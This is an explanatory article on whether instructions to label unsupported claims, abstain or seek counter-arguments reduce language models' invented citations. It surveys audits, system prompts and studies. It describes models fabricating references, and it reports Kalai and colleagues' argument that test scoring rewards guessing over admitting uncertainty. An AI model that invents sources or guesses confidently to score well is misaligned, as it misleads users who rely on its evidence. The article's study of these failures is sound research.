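# Instructing language models to label unsupported claims and seek counter-arguments: does it reduce invented evidence?

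## What do these instructions ask for, and what are they meant to prevent?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its answers tend to read smoothly whether or not they are true, and people who ask for evidence sometimes get studies, court cases or quotations that do not exist. This is usually called hallucination. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, uses the word for text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context". Many users and companies try to reduce hallucination with written instructions telling the model to mark claims it cannot support, admit when it cannot verify a source, or look for arguments against its own conclusion.

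Suppose a student asks whether taking lecture notes by hand is better for learning than typing them, and a model answers:

> Yes, handwriting seems to help. Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014) found that students who took notes longhand did better on conceptual questions than students who typed. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) showed that the advantage of handwriting lasts for at least a week. Halvorsen and Pryce (2019), in the *Journal of Classroom Cognition*, found the same effect in 1,200 schoolchildren. Most universities now advise students to leave their laptops at home.

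Mueller and Oppenheimer's article is real and reports this finding. Roediger and Karpicke's article is also real, but their experiments compared taking a memory test with rereading a text, not handwriting with typing. Citing it here is therefore a misattributed citation, meaning a reference to a real work that does not support the claim attached to it. Halvorsen, Pryce, their journal and their schoolchildren are invented for this example, so the reference to their work is a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a work, case or document that does not exist. The sentence about universities is an unsupported claim, meaning a statement, true or false, for which the answer gives no evidence.

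A one-minute search of a library catalogue is enough to show that Halvorsen and Pryce is made up, but a reader has to open Roediger and Karpicke's article to see that it has been misused.

### How common are fabricated citations?

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of fabricated citations so far, from an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The researchers searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real titles always fail to match because of garbled formatting or obscure venues, so they used the failure rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (preprints in biology), 0.27%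 in the journal articles of PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN (an archive for social science and law). If the trend held to December, the papers added to these four collections in 2025 contained 146,932 fabricated citations.

Fabricated citations are spread thinly across many papers, so a few careless authors do not account for them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. The estimate is probably low because the method tests only whether a title exists. It misses misattributed citations, which the researchers consider more common and harder to detect. The method also measures what authors let through rather than what models produce, and it does not record what instructions those authors had given the models.

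### Standing text and single requests

The student could add a line to the question, such as "only cite papers you are sure exist", and it would apply to that one answer. A system instruction is standing text, set by a developer or user, that the model reads before every conversation. Developers usually call theirs a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own prompt gives Claude current information and encourages certain behaviours. Users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can write their own standing text in a settings box for "custom instructions".

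People write standing instructions without knowing what questions will follow, so the wording has to suit a recipe as well as a literature review, and it may conflict with a user's later request. OpenAI settles such conflicts by rank. Its *Model Release Notes* give the order adopted in September 2025, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. Models follow standing instructions largely because of post-training, which comes after training on next-word prediction and teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

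What an instruction such as "verify this" asks for also depends on whether the model has sources to consult. With retrieval, the user or the surrounding software gives the model documents or search results to answer from, so the instruction is clear. In closed-book use, the model answers only from what it learned in training. It can't look up a reference, so at most it can estimate its own reliability.

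### Wordings in circulation

One set of instructions widely shared among users is the "Reality Filter", which came from a Reddit thread and has versions for ChatGPT and other chatbots. Its first rule is "Never present generated, inferred, speculated, or deduced content as fact." When the model cannot verify something directly, it must write "I cannot verify this" or one of two similar sentences. It must tag unverified content at the start of the sentence as [Inference], [Speculation] or [Unverified]. Another rule is "If any part is unverified, label the entire response." The model must also label any claim about how language models behave, and strong words such as "guarantee" and "eliminates" unless a source backs them. If it breaks the rules, it must post a correction.

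Read literally, the first rule applies to everything a language model writes, because the model generates all of its text. A model that followed it strictly would tag every sentence of a closed-book answer, and the tags would carry no information. The prompt can only work if the model departs from the literal meaning of "unverified" and uses it for something closer to "less sure than usual".

Mythos, a website, offers a variant named the Anti-Hallucination Protocol. It adds a fourth tag, [GENERALIZATION], and bans stock phrases unless the model can cite a source. For instance, instead of "Studies show...", the model must write that it cannot cite specific studies. Mythos says the prompt reduced false factual claims by 94% and eliminated fake citations, but it gives no method or number of questions, so the figures deserve no weight. In *The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter*, Bhargava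 accepts that such prompts sometimes work but argues that this is not good enough. Bhargava reports no test either.

*Safeguards against GenAI hallucination in literature reviews* (Times Higher Education, 2026), by three accounting scholars at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China, offers a more careful template for a single request. The template, which ends with "Silence is preferable to fabrication", tells the model to cite only articles it is confident exist and to write "I cannot verify this reference" where it is not certain. Each entry needs full bibliographic details, a DOI (the permanent identifier of a published article) if the model knows it, and one exact sentence from the article with its location. The model must not cite an article it cannot quote. The user specifies how many papers to find, but the model must "return fewer papers rather than inventing any".

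Both texts ask for abstention, which means declining to give an answer or a source instead of guessing. The Reality Filter has the rule "Do not guess or fill gaps," and the template adds permission to return fewer papers than the user asked for. The demand for a verbatim sentence looks weaker, because although it makes inventing a source harder, a model that can invent a title can also invent a sentence to go with it. In addition to the prompt, the article tells researchers to check every suggested reference through its DOI.

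Anthropic gives developers similar advice, mostly for work with documents. Its first technique is to give Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", which the company says "can drastically reduce false information", though it cites no figure. An earlier version of the guide, Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, called this permission a "way out" and recommended it more for factual questions than for analytical ones. For long documents, the current guide recommends having Claude copy relevant passages word for word before it starts the task. After drafting, Claude can also look for a quotation to support each claim, delete any claim that has none, and mark the gap with empty brackets.

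Anthropic's *System Prompts* archives the instructions for its chatbot, Claude, which have changed over time. Prompts from July, September and October 2024 include a rule for any answer that names articles, papers or books. Claude had to tell the user that it had no search or database and "may hallucinate citations, so the human should double check its citations". Another rule required a similar warning on very obscure topics, the kind found only once or twice on the internet. An October 2024 prompt also limited caveats to one sentence per response, so a warning about citations had to share that sentence with any other caveat.

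A later text in the same archive is stricter than the 2024 rule, which allowed such citations with a warning. It mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it must date from 2025 or after. When someone asks for papers or books on a niche topic, Claude should explain what it knows, avoid citing particular works, and tell the person that it cannot share such references without search. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the prompt of 9 November 2026, which has a more general rule that if Claude is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, it should say so and suggest turning on web search.

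Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggested that a system prompt often amounts to a list of "things the model used to do before it was told not to". If so, the 2024 line is evidence that Claude was inventing citations often enough for Anthropic to want a warning. The published texts are incomplete, though, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, taken from some chats with web search turned off. When Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, questioned Claude about a rule missing from the published text, the replies described further instructions, including guidelines for web search and citations. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic discloses.

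OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that "outlines the intended behavior" of its models, and the April 2025 version lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the harm from factual errors (OpenAI, 2025). In the February 2025 version, "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, while "Do not lie" ranked one step higher, at user level, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Expressing doubt was thus a default that a user could switch off, for example by asking for answers without caveats. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The document describes partly current behaviour and partly a target, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains, so a rule in it doesn't prove that the models comply.

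### What a label attaches to and what it reports

Most of these texts call for a confidence label, which is a word, tag or number in the answer that shows how well supported a claim is. A reader who sees a warning on a whole answer has to guess which part may be wrong. A tag on a sentence narrows the search, although one sentence can contain both a true finding and a false sample size. A note on a reference can show whether the work exists without showing whether it supports the claim.

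The labels also differ in how finely they grade confidence. [Unverified] is either present or absent. The web guide *Prompt Engineering* has the model mark each claim HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. A number, such as "70% likely", is finer still, and anyone can test it by collecting all the claims marked 70% and counting how many are correct. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims turn out to be correct. Words such as "likely" can be tested the same way only after someone assigns them a probability.

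Some labels indicate how sure the model is of a claim, while others indicate where the claim came from, and the two are easy to confuse. [Inference] indicates origin, which doesn't determine certainty, since an inference can be close to certain and a claim taken directly from a source can be doubtful. The template in *Prompt Engineering* mixes the two. Its HIGH label sounds like a degree of confidence but is defined by origin, as "Based directly on stated information".

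| Instruction | Attaches to | Scale | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Filter | Sentence, and the whole answer if any part is unverified | Three unranked tags | Origin, mixed with lack of checking |
| Times Higher Education template | Reference | Yes or no | Whether the model is sure the work exists |
| Anthropic, check after drafting | Claim | Yes or no | Whether a supplied document supports it |
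| Anthropic, 2024 prompts | Whole answer | One fixed warning | A general limit of the model |
| *Prompt Engineering* | Claim | Four graded words | Origin, in the vocabulary of confidence |

"How sure the model is" also needs a definition. Researchers call this intrinsic confidence and usually estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the model repeats the claim. Suppose the model gives Mueller and Oppenheimer as authors in ten attempts out of ten, but gives different authors for the schoolchildren study each time. Its intrinsic confidence is high for the real article and low for the invented one. A model expresses uncertainty faithfully when the confidence its words convey matches its intrinsic confidence, so here a faithful answer would hedge on the schoolchildren study and cite Mueller and Oppenheimer without hedging. A faithful answer can still mislead,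 because a model that flatly states the same false claim ten times out of ten is expressing its confidence faithfully but is badly calibrated.

### What a counter-argument requirement adds

A label applies to a single claim or reference. A counter-argument requirement tells the model to state the best case against a conclusion, before or after giving it, so it concerns whether the evidence supports that conclusion. An answer can leave out all the studies that point the other way even when every citation in it is real and accurate, and labels would not reveal the omission.

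In its November 2026 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to end with opposing perspectives or disputes over the evidence when someone asks for a persuasive case, "even for positions it agrees with". Claude is also to add a few sentences giving the strongest arguments on the other side when a question calls for a judgment on a politician or party, but not when it calls only for information about them. These instructions are evidently meant to keep Claude fair on contested subjects. It is less obvious whether they also reduce invented evidence, because searching for objections might expose a weak source or might create a demand for more sources.

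### The opening answer under each instruction

Here is the note-taking answer as the writers of the Reality Filter presumably want it to look:

> [Unverified] Parts of this answer are unverified. [Inference] Handwriting seems to help. Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014) found that students who took notes longhand did better on conceptual questions than students who typed. I cannot verify that the advantage lasts for a week, or that anyone has found it in schoolchildren. [Speculation] Many universities may advise students to leave their laptops at home.

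Everything in this version rests on the model putting the tags in the right places.

The Times Higher Education template should remove Halvorsen and Pryce, or replace them with "I cannot verify this reference", and add a quoted sentence to the other two entries. It might not remove Roediger and Karpicke, because the rule requires only an exact sentence from the article, even if that sentence is unrelated to handwriting. An alert reader might notice that the quotation is about memory tests. The template has no rule for the uncited remark about universities.

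Anthropic's check after drafting needs documents, so suppose the student has uploaded the two real articles. The result is short:

> Students who took notes longhand did better on conceptual questions than students who typed [quotation from Mueller and Oppenheimer]. [] [] []

All three faults are gone. The cost is that any true statement from outside the two articles would disappear with them.

Under the 2024 system prompt the original answer stays as it was, with one more sentence at the end:

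> I don't have access to search or a database and may hallucinate citations, so please double-check these.

The warning falls equally on the real article and the invented one. Under the 2025 rule, if Claude judged the topic to be niche, it would describe the finding in general terms and name no studies at all, which protects the student from Halvorsen and Pryce and also withholds Mueller and Oppenheimer. The November 2026 prompt aims for something more selective:

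> Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014) found that people who took notes longhand did better on conceptual questions. I also recall a study of schoolchildren, but I'm not certain of it, and a web search would help check.

The Model Spec prescribes no set wording, and an answer in its spirit would look much the same.

A counter-argument requirement leaves every sentence of the original in place, fabricated citation included, and adds to it:

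> The strongest argument against this conclusion is that students who type can record more of a lecture, and fuller notes may be more useful when they revise.

The objection is reasonable, and it arrives without a source, so under the Reality Filter it would need a tag of its own.

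## Why does a model invent a source, and what in a prompt makes it worse?

The invented study of schoolchildren in the note-taking answer has two surnames, a year, a journal and a sample size, each in its usual place. A model can produce a reference like that even if every reference in its training data was correct. One reason is that training teaches the form of references far better than their contents. Another is that developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. The wording of a prompt can also increase or reduce how often a model guesses.

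### Learning the form of a reference

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That text includes many reference lists, which all follow a few patterns, such as surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages. These patterns appear millions of times, but most individual works appear rarely. When a prompt calls for a reference that the model has not memorised, the model still predicts one word after another and fills each slot with something that often appears there.

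*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) describes a citation invented by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Asked for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, the model returned a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the four listed authors do publish together, the journal is real, and a real paper has a title that starts with "RFM and CLV". The rest of the title and the volume and page numbers are made up.

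Niimi then had GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the references that matched a real paper, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Niimi used citation count as a proxy for how often a reference appeared in the training data, which outsiders can't measure directly. Niimi estimated from a fitted curve that GPT-4.1 begins to shift from improvising references to recalling them at about 90 citations. Above roughly 1,250 citations, it reproduced references almost word for word.

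GPT-4.1 also got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than other parts of a reference. Co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count, and Niimi suspects that the model supplies a typical year for the topic. GPT-4.1 also mixed up famous papers. It credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", apparently combining their two well-known papers on generative adversarial networks with the title of somebody's survey.

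This study covers one model and one field, and the correlation leaves out the 17 invented papers because they have no citation counts. It therefore shows only that the model garbled little-cited works more than famous ones. It is reasonable to infer that models invent works where they have memorized the least, but the correlation doesn't establish this.

If models invent references by filling slots with plausible material, the invented references should differ from one attempt to the next, while memorised ones should recur. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found this pattern after running the same prompts three times on each of ten models. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references that appeared in at least two runs. A model's intrinsic confidence is therefore a useful indicator of whether a source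 exists, and an instruction to flag doubtful references could draw on it.

### Why correct training data is not enough

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a mathematical account of how pretraining leads to errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with the same authors and central result, plus new experiments.

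The argument compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true ones from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes has a lower limit set by its error rate when it sorts:

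err(writing) ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could make. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small as well, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, no sorter can pick out the right date, so err(sorting) is high and err(writing) must be high too. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn.

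A related theorem covers arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem doesn't fully apply to references, according to the *Nature* version, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few references should appear only once. Models still invent references, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

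Niimi's estimate fits that suggestion. If GPT-4.1 needs around 90 citations before it starts to recall a reference, it will mostly fail to recall a paper with 30, even though such a paper is far from a one-off. Most published papers have fewer than 90 citations, so most of the literature counts as "rarely seen".

### Why guessing pays

A finished model could still say that it doesn't know instead of inventing an answer, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point against the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Post-training is the obvious place to teach abstention, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it only partly succeeds because most of the tests that developers care about mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. Of the ten influential tests they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives only a little.

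Suppose a model could give a reference that has a 40% chance of being real. Under ordinary marking, where a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, giving the reference earns 0.4 points on average and leaving it out earns 0. Giving it would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

The remedy they favour is to set a confidence threshold, t, and tell the model about it: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns 1 and declining still earns 0. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the same reference is worth

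0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points,

so the model does better to leave it out. A reference with exactly a 75% chance of being real is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as leaving it out, which is why the penalty has this form. The choice of t depends on the harm an error does. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point and the 40% reference is worth −0.2. At t = 0.9 an error costs 9 points and the reference is worth −5.

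The scoring rule changes which of two OpenAI models from 2025 ranks higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, answering 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and declining earns 0, GPT-5-mini comes first, with an average of about −0.5 points per question against about −2.1 for o4-mini.

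How often GPT-5-mini declines to answer also depends heavily on the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction saying that errors carried no penalty and that it should always give its best guess, the model answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

Instructions in the other direction had a weaker effect. In February 2026 the researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with various stated thresholds. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the threshold went up. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four still averaged negative scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

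In the same experiment, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and its correct answers from 49% to 42%, as calculated from the published scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy might pass over this useful safeguard because accuracy fell by seven points.

The arithmetic of the incentives is hard to dispute, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem they explain, because nobody trained one model under each marking scheme and compared the results. Developers are well known to choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, but the rest of the argument is inference.

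### Fabrication rates in 2026

The broadest recent comparison is from medicine. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models to supply it in full. They tested the models without web search in April and July 2026. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers counted a response as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes.

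Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. Individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%, and they got every checked detail right in only 31.8% of responses. Among each developer's models, the smallest found the fewest real papers. The test may be harder than an everyday request, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference and there may be no real paper that fits them well.

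Claude Opus 4.8's low fabrication rate comes largely from abstention. It declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. If naming any real paper earns 1 point and naming a fabricated one loses 3, Opus 4.8 averages about 0.07 points per passage and Sonnet 4.5 at least 0.45. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, so Opus 4.8 probably withheld many references it could have supplied. A low fabrication rate is worth less if the model reaches it by declining almost everything, so tests of an instruction should also count the references lost.

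Even when a cited paper existed and its identifier worked, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had made up the others, much as Niimi's ordering would predict. But Niimi's finding about years did not hold here: the year was right in 95.8% of these references. The difference may be because the models had learned these papers well enough to give a working identifier.

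### Demands a model can only appear to meet

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested how added demands change the result. They wrote 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports...", covering fields from software engineering to the humanities, and put each to four models in five versions:

- The plain version asked for a paragraph with five references.
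- A second version added a strict range of publication years. Every range ended in 2025, and the typical one was five years long.
- The survey version asked for a review organised into three or four approaches, with eight references.
- The non-disclosure version told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, as some commercial products do.
- The last version combined all three demands.

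The models worked closed-book. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B all date from 2024, and the fourth was a version of Claude Sonnet. A program looked up the resulting 17,443 references in two scholarly databases. These are the shares that it confirmed as real:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
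| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Restricting references to a range of years increased invention more than any other single demand, even though at most 2.7% of the references fell outside the range. A model can give "2023" as the year whether or not it has memorised a paper from 2023. GPT-4o could not have memorised anything published after its release in May 2024, but it still supplied the five references requested for each question. Someone who checked only the dates and formatting would conclude that the instruction had worked.

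The survey version, which asked for more references, raised Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references but lowered Qwen's. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude Sonnet had enough real references to draw on. If so, asking for more lowers the share only when a model doesn't remember enough real ones. The non-disclosure rule made little difference.

The percentages in the table understate how many references were real, though probably not by much. The program left between 36% and 61% of references unresolved, meaning it found a partial match. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, while 15 remained unclear. Dividing the unresolved references in those proportions did not change the direction of any effect.

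In Naser's audit, too, all ten models did worse when asked for recent work. The models were mostly small or mid-sized and released between 2024 and early 2026, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. When the prompt asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, 74.1% of references failed the check, against 55.0% when it asked for the most important papers on the same topic. Web search doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles of real papers and let them search. The details the models gave were still 27.7 percentage points less accurate for recent papers than for popular ones.

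Naser counted a reference as failed if it scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to a real one. By that standard, the ten models' overall failure rates ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). But 71 of 75 references sampled from the band just below the cutoff were real. Counting that whole band as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, which is probably closer to how often these models invent a work outright. The overall rates also appear to include prompts that asked the models to choose from a supplied list of papers, which would explain why they are lower than the rates for recent and important work.

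### Asking for citations at all

Naser also reports that no model produced a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any, and concludes that prompts induce fabrication. The appendix weakens this conclusion because it shows that those prompts included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." The result shows that models obey a ban on citations. Finding out what they do by default would require prompts that neither request nor forbid citations.

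In *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, Hung, Ward and colleagues put 40 questions about preparing dental cavities to GPT-5 in August 2025, when it was newly released. Half ended with "Please cite peer-reviewed dental research" and half said nothing about sources. The request made citations far more common. They appeared in 19 of the 20 answers with it and in 5 of the 20 without it. The researchers did not check whether the cited works existed. Their raters scored the answers with the request somewhat higher for factual accuracy, but they agreed so poorly with one another on this measure that the difference means little.

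Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter citation rules. The systems were Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1 (both from late 2025), ChatGPT 4o (from 2024) and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter rules had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such rules more often contained unsupported claims. Nine documents per system is a small sample, but the trade-off is plausible. A model with a weak basis for a claim can leave it uncited or attach a doubtful reference, and a strict citation rule forbids the first option. The uncited claim may mislead readers less, because it doesn't look as though anyone has checked it.

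The most direct countermeasure is to forbid fabrication, but there is little evidence here on whether that works. Naser's main prompt, which produced the figures for recent and important papers, included both "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and "List at least 8 papers." A model that is confident of only five papers can't follow both instructions. The high failure rates suggest that the models mostly followed the second, although the first may have helped somewhat, since Naser didn't test the prompt without it. The Times Higher Education template avoids this conflict by accepting a shorter list.

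Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026), in *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, compared prompts with and without a ban on invented references. In April 2026 they asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for references on ten topics in endodontics, the branch of dentistry that deals with root canals. One prompt was a plain request, another required papers indexed in the medical database PubMed, and a third told the model to act as an expert librarian and give "only real, verifiable references". The average accuracy score, out of 2, was slightly higher with the librarian prompt than with the plain one, at 1.28 against 1.22 for GPT-5 and 1.88 against 1.70 for Claude. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered much more, with 79.3% of Claude's references fully correct against 25.3% of GPT-5's.

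Only two of the 300 references were fabricated, one from each model, so this result is weak evidence about whether a ban on fabrication works. The topics were well studied, and the researchers used the public chat websites, where web search may have helped. References produced under the PubMed requirement had more wrong titles (37%, against 24% for the plain request) and more wrong journals (24% against 13%). Like the range of years, the PubMed requirement limited which papers the models could cite, and they could appear to meet it more easily than they could actually meet it.

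### Asking for short answers

A system instruction that doesn't mention sources can also raise the risk. The testing company Giskard's Phare benchmark measures how well models avoid false content and correct false claims. On this benchmark, instructions such as "Answer briefly" lowered models' resistance to hallucination by up to 20%, according to The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate*. Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini got clearly worse, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly changed. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the benchmark covers false statements in general, so how much such instructions affect citations in current models is unknown.

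Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false claim takes more words than going along with it. Confident openings from users, such as "I am 100% sure that...", had a similar effect, making some models up to 15% less likely to correct a false claim. Brevity is among the most common requests in system instructions, partly because longer answers cost more and take longer to generate. It also conflicts with requests for confidence labels and counter-arguments, which make answers longer. A developer who wants answers to be both short and honest should specify which takes priority.

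## How accurately do models apply the labels?

If a closed-book model tags the invented study of schoolchildren as [Unverified] and leaves Mueller and Oppenheimer untagged, it has done so without checking where either claim came from. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and the finished model holds the combined effect of all the text, with no record of which document supplied which claim. The model predicts the words of a label just as it predicts the words of a reference, so even a tag that describes a claim's origin, such as [Inference], is a guess.

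A model's label could still be a good guess. Naser found that references a model repeats are more often real, and a model's internal activity may also differ when it invents something. But these signals can improve its labels only if the model has learned to put them into words.

### What makes a label useful

A label is useful only if it separates good claims from bad ones. Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gives ten references, and four of them are fabricated. It labels 60% of the fabricated references and 20% of the real ones as unverified. Averaged over many such answers, the references divide like this:

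| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Real | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Total | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Share fabricated | 67% | 25% | 40% |

If a reader relies only on the unlabelled references, the risk that each one is fabricated is 25%, down from 40%. That is a real gain, but the answer still contains four fabricated references because labelling doesn't remove them. Deleting every labelled reference would remove 2.4 fabricated references and 1.2 real ones, leaving 1.6 fabricated references in the answer.

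If the model had also labelled 60% of the real references, both columns would be 40% fabricated and the labels would not help the reader identify fabricated references. So the number of labels in an answer doesn't show how useful they are. Their usefulness also depends on the share of references that are fabricated. If only ten of 100 references were fabricated, a model with the original labelling rates would label six of those ten and 18 real ones, so three in four labels would be false alarms.

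Researchers often summarize this kind of separation with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim carries a less confident label than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Labels assigned at random score 0.5 and perfect labels score 1. In the example, if a fabricated reference is paired with a real one, the model labels only the fabricated one 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and treats the two alike 44% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44 / 2 = 0.70.

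Models do worse than this when nobody asks them to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones, an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge was a useful warning. But the absence of a hedge was almost no reassurance, because unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with about 44% for all answers, a figure implied by the published rates.

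Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out what they referred to, so a model could answer only by guessing which person or thing the user meant. The models got 52.0% of these answers wrong. Even so, they hedged their wrong answers here about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). Only 27 of 471 answers stated what the model had assumed or mentioned the missing detail. A model is in a similar position when asked for evidence it has never seen.

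### Estimating how sure a model is

A model may give a wrong answer without a hedge because its confidence in a false claim is high, or because its confidence is low but its wording doesn't reflect that. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of intrinsic confidence that doesn't depend on the model's wording.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, estimated a model's confidence by resampling. They split the model's answer into separate assertions and had the model answer the same question 20 more times. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each new answer was consistent with each assertion. An assertion that agrees with 15 of the 20 new answers and conflicts with five gets a confidence of 0.75. A new answer that neither agrees nor conflicts with the assertion counts as half an agreement.

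Gemini also rated how decisive each assertion sounded, from 0 for completely hesitant to 1 for completely certain. For an answer with N assertions, the faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

This example scores two assertions from the note-taking answer, again with invented numbers. The model states Mueller and Oppenheimer's finding without hedging (decisiveness 1) and repeats it in every resample (confidence 1), so the gap is 0. It also states the schoolchildren study without hedging, but that study appears in only one in 20 resamples (confidence 0.05), so the gap is 0.95. The faithfulness score is 1 − 0.95/2, or about 0.53. If the model had written "I vaguely recall a study of schoolchildren" and Gemini had rated its decisiveness at 0.25, the gap would have been 0.20 and the score 0.90.

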